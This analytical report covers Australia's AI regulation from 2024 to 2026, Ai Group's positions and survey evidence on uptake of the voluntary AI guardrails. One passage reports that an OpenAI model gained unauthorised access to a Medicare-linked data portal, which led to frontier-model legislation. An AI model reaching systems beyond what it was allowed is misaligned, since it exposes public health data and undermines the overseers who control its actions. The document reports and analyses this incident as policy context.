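On 15 July 2026 the government announced a set of Australian Standards for AI. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, these would become law, which the government expected to happen early in 2027. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Albanese and two of his ministers, Ayres and Charlton, concentrated on data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently. They also promised artists control over the use of their work to train AI. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the work.

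The law firm White & Case described the announcement as a reversal from voluntary standards to a mandatory framework. That is true of the government's general direction, but for a manufacturer that buys its AI, the July standards contained little that resembled the 2024 guardrails.

Ai Group called coordination from the prime minister's department "sensible", but warned that over-regulation would reduce Australia's competitiveness and productivity. It asked the government to clarify whether businesses should expect a heavy or a hidden hand. Its support for coordination is slightly at odds with the joint statement against central stewardship. The difference is probably that the Office of AI would coordinate government policy, while the business bodies had objected to government steering how the economy adopts AI.

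The government also set out its AI safety priorities that July, which according to the Attorney-General's Department included a digital duty of care for AI companies, further privacy reform and a review of consumer law. The government left workplace AI to a forum of government, employers and unions under the employment minister. In 2024, Ai Group had wanted the workplace to be treated separately, but a forum that includes unions may lead to the kind of rules it opposed in 2025.

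A security incident then led to stricter plans for AI developers. OpenAI reported that one of its models had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation the same day for frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). These companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and quickly report incidents to the government. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure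 of the companies' safety frameworks. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government had not set a date for introducing the legislation.

The plan revives the part of the 2024 proposal aimed at general-purpose models, but only for the developers of the most powerful ones. It does not cover employers that use AI to screen job applicants. Ai Group's main objection in 2024 was the burden on SMEs, which hardly applies to duties on a few very large developers. Ai Group warned about over-regulation in July, before the government announced these duties, so the warning was not a response to them.

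Parliament was meanwhile conducting its own inquiry through the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which both houses had agreed to establish on 20 August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a separate employer group from Ai Group, told the inquiry that businesses increasingly want practical guidance for their own industries (The Queenslander, *Business lobby looks beyond the hype and risks of AI*, 2026).

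The ACTU disagreed with Ai Group about workplace law in its evidence to the committee. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the ACTU's secretary, Melissa Donnelly, said existing rules did not adequately protect workers from job losses, surveillance or the use of their work to train AI without proper consent. She wanted a regulator with enforcement powers. Ai Group had stressed how many workplace laws already exist, but even a large number of laws may not cover a new form of monitoring, so both groups can be right.

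The committee's final report contains more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, published on 24 November, the committee supported an AI safety regulator and proposed programs to help SMEs benefit from AI. It also recommended that the government encourage employers to consult workers earlier, before introducing AI tools. This is much milder than the enforceable rules the ACTU wanted, but goes further than Ai Group did in 2025, when it said that involving workers was sometimes undesirable. The government was considering the recommendations, which had no legal force.

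## Uptake among member businesses

Ai Group does not appear to have published a figure for how many of its members adopted the voluntary guardrails. Its surveys cover technology in general and the use of AI. National surveys cover the guardrails but do not give separate results for Ai Group's members. The standard had no certification, so only a survey could have counted the businesses that followed it, and the missing figure is not evidence that uptake was low.

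The available evidence can show roughly how many members were using AI when the standard came out, and how many Australian organisations in general said they had it in place.

### Ai Group's 2024 technology survey

The standard came out while Ai Group was running its first survey of members' technology use, in August and September 2024. Leaders of 182 private-sector businesses responded. Together these businesses had 27,271 employees and revenue of just under $14 billion in 2023. About 65% were industrial firms (manufacturing, construction, mining and defence), and the rest provided services such as IT, transport, retail and finance. Ai Group weighted the answers by employment in each size group, so small businesses, which made up 32% of respondents, count for about 42% of the results.

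Ai Group found that 52% of businesses were adopting some form of AI. The rate was 56% in services and 38% among industrial firms, and it was higher in larger businesses. Its survey counted AI built into software a business already had, such as a chatbot or a customer database. Only 4% of businesses named AI as a leading priority for 2025.

These percentages are probably best treated as approximate. For the overall rate to be 52%, service firms would need more than three-quarters of the weight, but they were about a third of respondents. The overall rate for adopting new technology (84%) is higher than the rates for both industrial firms (83%) and service firms (73%), which no weighted average could produce. Ai Group may have calculated the sector figures on a different basis from the totals.

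Official statistics also point to lower AI use across the economy. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* draws on a survey of nearly 7,000 businesses between October 2025 and February 2026. Information, media and telecommunications had the highest rate of any industry, at 38%, so the rate for all businesses must have been lower. Ai Group's weighting gives large employers more influence, which could explain part of the difference. Members keen on new technology may also have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

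A business can use AI without following the guardrails. For example, a manufacturer whose sales software gained an AI assistant in an update counts as adopting AI, even if nobody there has tested the assistant or taken responsibility for it. A business could also follow several guardrails without using AI, by assessing a hiring tool, finding bias and deciding not to buy it.

### Regulation as an obstacle

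The most common obstacles to adopting AI were workforce capability (51%) and a lack of product knowledge and understanding (48%). Fewer businesses named an unclear return on investment (27%), perceived business risk (26%) or financial considerations (21%). The two most common obstacles would also make the guardrails harder to follow, because a business that does not understand an AI product would struggle to decide how to test it.

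Ai Group gave regulation more weight than these answers suggest. In its release on the survey, it named workforce capability and regulatory gaps as the biggest inhibitors of technology investment, and Willox said businesses were nervous about "immature AI regulations". When asked about technology in general, 54% of businesses named workforce capability as an obstacle, but only 2% named regulatory factors.

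Regulatory gaps could still be among the biggest obstacles to adopting AI, because businesses may be less sure of the rules for AI than of those for other technologies. But Ai Group's written findings give no percentage for regulation as an obstacle to AI. The closest evidence is the 26% who perceived a business risk, a category that includes cybersecurity, and comments from individual members. One electrical equipment manufacturer worried about unintended consequences if AI lacked appropriate controls. Some members evidently wanted clearer safety guidance, which the voluntary standard offered, but this does not show that regulatory gaps were among the biggest obstacles.

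In the survey for Ai Group's *Australian Industry Outlook for 2026*, 225 business leaders described their expectations for the year. Nearly half (49%) planned to spend more on technology, and 33% named the compliance burden as a leading negative influence on their business. Comments on regulation were more negative than those on any other subject. These findings cover all kinds of regulation, so they do not show what members thought of AI rules, but they suggest that many would have been wary of new duties.

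### National evidence on the guardrails

The most detailed national evidence comes from the Responsible AI Index, which the research firm Fifth Quadrant produces with sponsorship from the National AI Centre. The index covers organisations with at least 20 employees that are already using or introducing AI. The sample may include some Ai Group members, but the results are not specific to them.

Fifth Quadrant surveyed 413 people with influence over their organisation's AI strategy for its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024). The survey ran in March and April 2024, months before the standard came out. An average of 78% agreed with each of eight statements about how well their organisation followed ethical principles for AI, but an average of only 29% had implemented the practice that Fifth Quadrant matched to each statement. The gap was widest for human-centred values, where 82% said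 their systems put people at the centre but 22% had assessed the risks and opportunities for human rights.

Husic released these results in *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption* on the same day as the standard. He reported that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, and that this was correct in only 29% of cases. That overstates the finding, because the 29% is an average across eight practices, not the share of businesses that passed a test. The size of the gap also depends on which practices Fifth Quadrant chose. For example, it matched the statement about complying with privacy and security rules to the practice of reporting security vulnerabilities, but a business could comply without having found any to report.

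Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), revised to fit the voluntary standard's ten guardrails, surveyed 418 decision makers in April and May 2025. About seven months after the standard's release, 33% said their organisation had it in place. Slightly more (36%) said the same of the international standard for AI management systems, and 46% named Australia's AI Ethics Principles, an older set of government guidelines.

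The survey also compared respondents' confidence with what their organisations had done:

| Guardrail | Highly confident in their performance | Related practice | Had implemented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 51% | Clearly designated roles for responsible AI | 25% |
| Testing | 54% | Regular, rigorous testing | 34% |
| Human oversight | 58% | Specific oversight and control measures | 23% |
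| Informing users | 54% | Telling staff, customers and others about AI use | 41% |
| Challenge | 57% | Recourse for members of the public whom AI harms | 30% |
| Records | 52% | Full documentation of AI development | 49% |

Fifth Quadrant named human oversight and testing as the areas with the largest gaps. The gap for human oversight is 35 points, but the published gap of 33 points for testing looks like an error. The underlying figures imply about 23 points, which is smaller than the gaps for accountability and challenge.

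The 33% figure is probably too high if it is meant to show full adoption. Only 25% of all respondents had clearly designated roles for responsible AI. Even if all of them were among the 33%, about a quarter of the organisations claiming to have the standard in place had not taken this basic step. Respondents may have meant only that they had started using the standard, or that someone had adopted it as policy.

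Multiplying the 52% of Ai Group's respondents who were adopting AI by this 33% gives a rough 17% for the share of members with the standard in place, which is little better than a guess. The two surveys took place more than six months apart and covered different businesses, and the index left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, which may have been less likely to adopt the standard.

The index is also partly relevant to Ai Group's argument about cost. In 2025, 54% of respondents said the benefits of building AI responsibly outweighed the costs, and 2% said the costs were greater. These organisations were largely free to choose their own practices and avoid those that seemed poor value, so their answers do not show what a small firm would pay if the law required it to meet all ten guardrails. But smaller organisations in the sample had made less progress, with those employing 20 to 99 people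 scoring 40 out of 100 on average, compared with 47 for those employing at least 1,000.

Ayres, in *Australian AI Adoption Tracker report shows business harnessing AI*, put the share of Australian SMEs adopting AI at 41%. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* gives a later figure of 43% for December 2025 to February 2026. The National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights* reports that limited, one-off use was declining in that period while broad use reached a seven-month high. Broader use gives a business more to manage, but these adoption rates do not show how many SMEs had taken up the practices for managing it.

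### Selective adoption

One objection to a voluntary standard is that businesses may adopt only the parts that suit them. For example, a business may keep good records because they help it run its own systems, but skip a complaints process, which mostly helps other people and may cost the business money when their complaints succeed.

The 2025 index gives this objection some support, although the differences are not large. Nearly half of organisations had documented their AI development, while 30% had set up recourse for people harmed by AI. For the next 12 months, 27% gave very high priority to data governance and 25% to record-keeping, while 19% gave it to processes for challenging AI and 18% to stakeholder engagement.

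Supplier checks may matter more for the Ai Group members that buy their AI. In the index, 67% of organisations used systems from outside vendors, but only 21% had assessed a vendor's claims about performance, the lowest rate for any of the 45 practices. The standard had advised deployers to request test results, but many buyers seem to have accepted vendors' claims without checking them.

Academics at RMIT University doubted that the standard would have much effect. *New Australian AI safety standard lacks teeth, say RMIT experts*, published about a week after the standard's release, reports that they considered it a step in the right direction but "ambiguous".

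Selective adoption is sometimes sensible. A factory that uses AI to inspect welds needs thorough testing more than it needs a policy on labelling AI-generated text. Organisations with many high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, scored higher on responsible practices (58 out of 100) than those with very few (34). Businesses may take more care where the risks are greater. But Fifth Quadrant's risk score rises with the number of ways an organisation uses AI, so the pattern may partly reflect size and experience.

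### Ai Group's promotion of responsible AI

Ai Group worked with the National AI Centre on a 2025 report about six companies that use AI. The report draws on interviews and consultations between May and October 2025. The voluntary standard was current for all but the last few days of that period. The executive summary published by Ai Group does not mention the guardrails.

The summary's advice nevertheless overlaps with them. It recommends that companies check their data quality, train staff for their roles, and set up frameworks for data security and ethics. It also recommends involving employees early and openly. That is a more positive view of consulting workers than Willox took the same year.

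The case studies show how much the guardrails could matter in ordinary businesses. Blackmores uses AI to give workers feedback on their posture and movement, which Ai Group says reduces injuries. Dux uses an AI voice agent to answer customers outside business hours. Under the guardrails, Dux would tell callers they were speaking to an AI system, and Blackmores would give workers a way to contest the system's use or its results. The summary describes the benefits of both systems but not these safeguards, though the companies may well have them. Ai Group set out to highlight AI's benefits for companies and their people, so the six cases are more useful as examples for other members than as evidence of typical practice.

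Louise McGrath discussed the subject again in a 2026 episode of *DBrief* with Lee Hickin, the centre's executive director. According to the takeaways Ai Group published, many Australian businesses use AI in limited and fairly shallow ways, and confidence, trust and leadership are often bigger barriers than access to technology. The national survey of SMEs gives some support to the point about trust. Dynamic Business reports that around 65% of SMEs not planning to adopt AI gave reasons that included distrust of AI decision-making.

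Another takeaway is that AI governance should be proportionate to an organisation's size, capability and risk profile. This improves on the certification tiers that Ai Group proposed in 2024, which did not account for risk. The takeaways do not make clear whether the idea came from McGrath, Hickin or both.

### From ten guardrails to six practices

The centre condensed the ten guardrails into six practices on 21 October 2025. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) also removed repetition and widened the audience to include developers. The practices are listed below with the guardrails they most closely match:

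1. Decide who is accountable (accountability).
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly (challenge and stakeholder engagement).
3. Measure and manage risks (risk management).
4. Share essential information (informing users, supply chain and records).
5. Test and monitor (testing, data and security).
6. Maintain human control (human oversight).

The guidance comes in two versions. *Foundations*, for organisations starting to use AI, has 13 steps for getting started and 17 for later. A business might begin by putting a senior leader in charge, writing an AI policy and asking its suppliers for proof of testing. The other version gives detailed instructions to organisations with more complex systems. The centre tells businesses that they do not need to do everything at once.

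According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Supporting safer AI adoption*, the guidance responds to industry feedback seeking "clearer, simpler and more actionable advice". Several of its features resemble what Ai Group requested in 2024. It gives businesses templates for an AI policy and an AI register, and a tool for screening risks. The register template partly answers Ai Group's question about which records to keep, although *Foundations* asks businesses to document every activity they carry out and sets no retention period.

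Other requests went unmet. *Foundations* offers no central repository for test results, government certification or grants. It asks businesses to share information such as the sources of training data across the supply chain, with no exception for trade secrets. Ai Group might therefore have preferred the old standard's wording on confidentiality, which protected commercially sensitive information.

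The resemblance does not show that Ai Group caused the change. The department credited industry in general, and the AIIA had also asked for help for small firms. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) separately called for "SME-friendly" ways to apply the standard. Ai Group had also asked for simpler ways to comply with a proposed law, whereas the centre was revising voluntary guidance.

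In a November 2025 briefing, *Governance doesn't stand still*, the law firm Allens told businesses that the new guidance replaced the standard. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources still offered the standard on a web page it updated on 2 December 2025, which described the guidance as an evolution of the standard. The department has since withdrawn the standard. Its undated notice describes the standard as "no longer in use" and directs businesses to the National AI Centre's *Essential AI practices*.

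That collection keeps the division between foundations and implementation. It also includes guidance on when and how businesses should tell people they have used AI to create or change content. Ai Group had wanted simple, standard methods for this. A member that had adopted the guardrails could keep most of its work, because accountability, testing, records and human oversight all remain. But future surveys will probably cover the new practices, so the number of members that followed the original ten guardrails may never be known.
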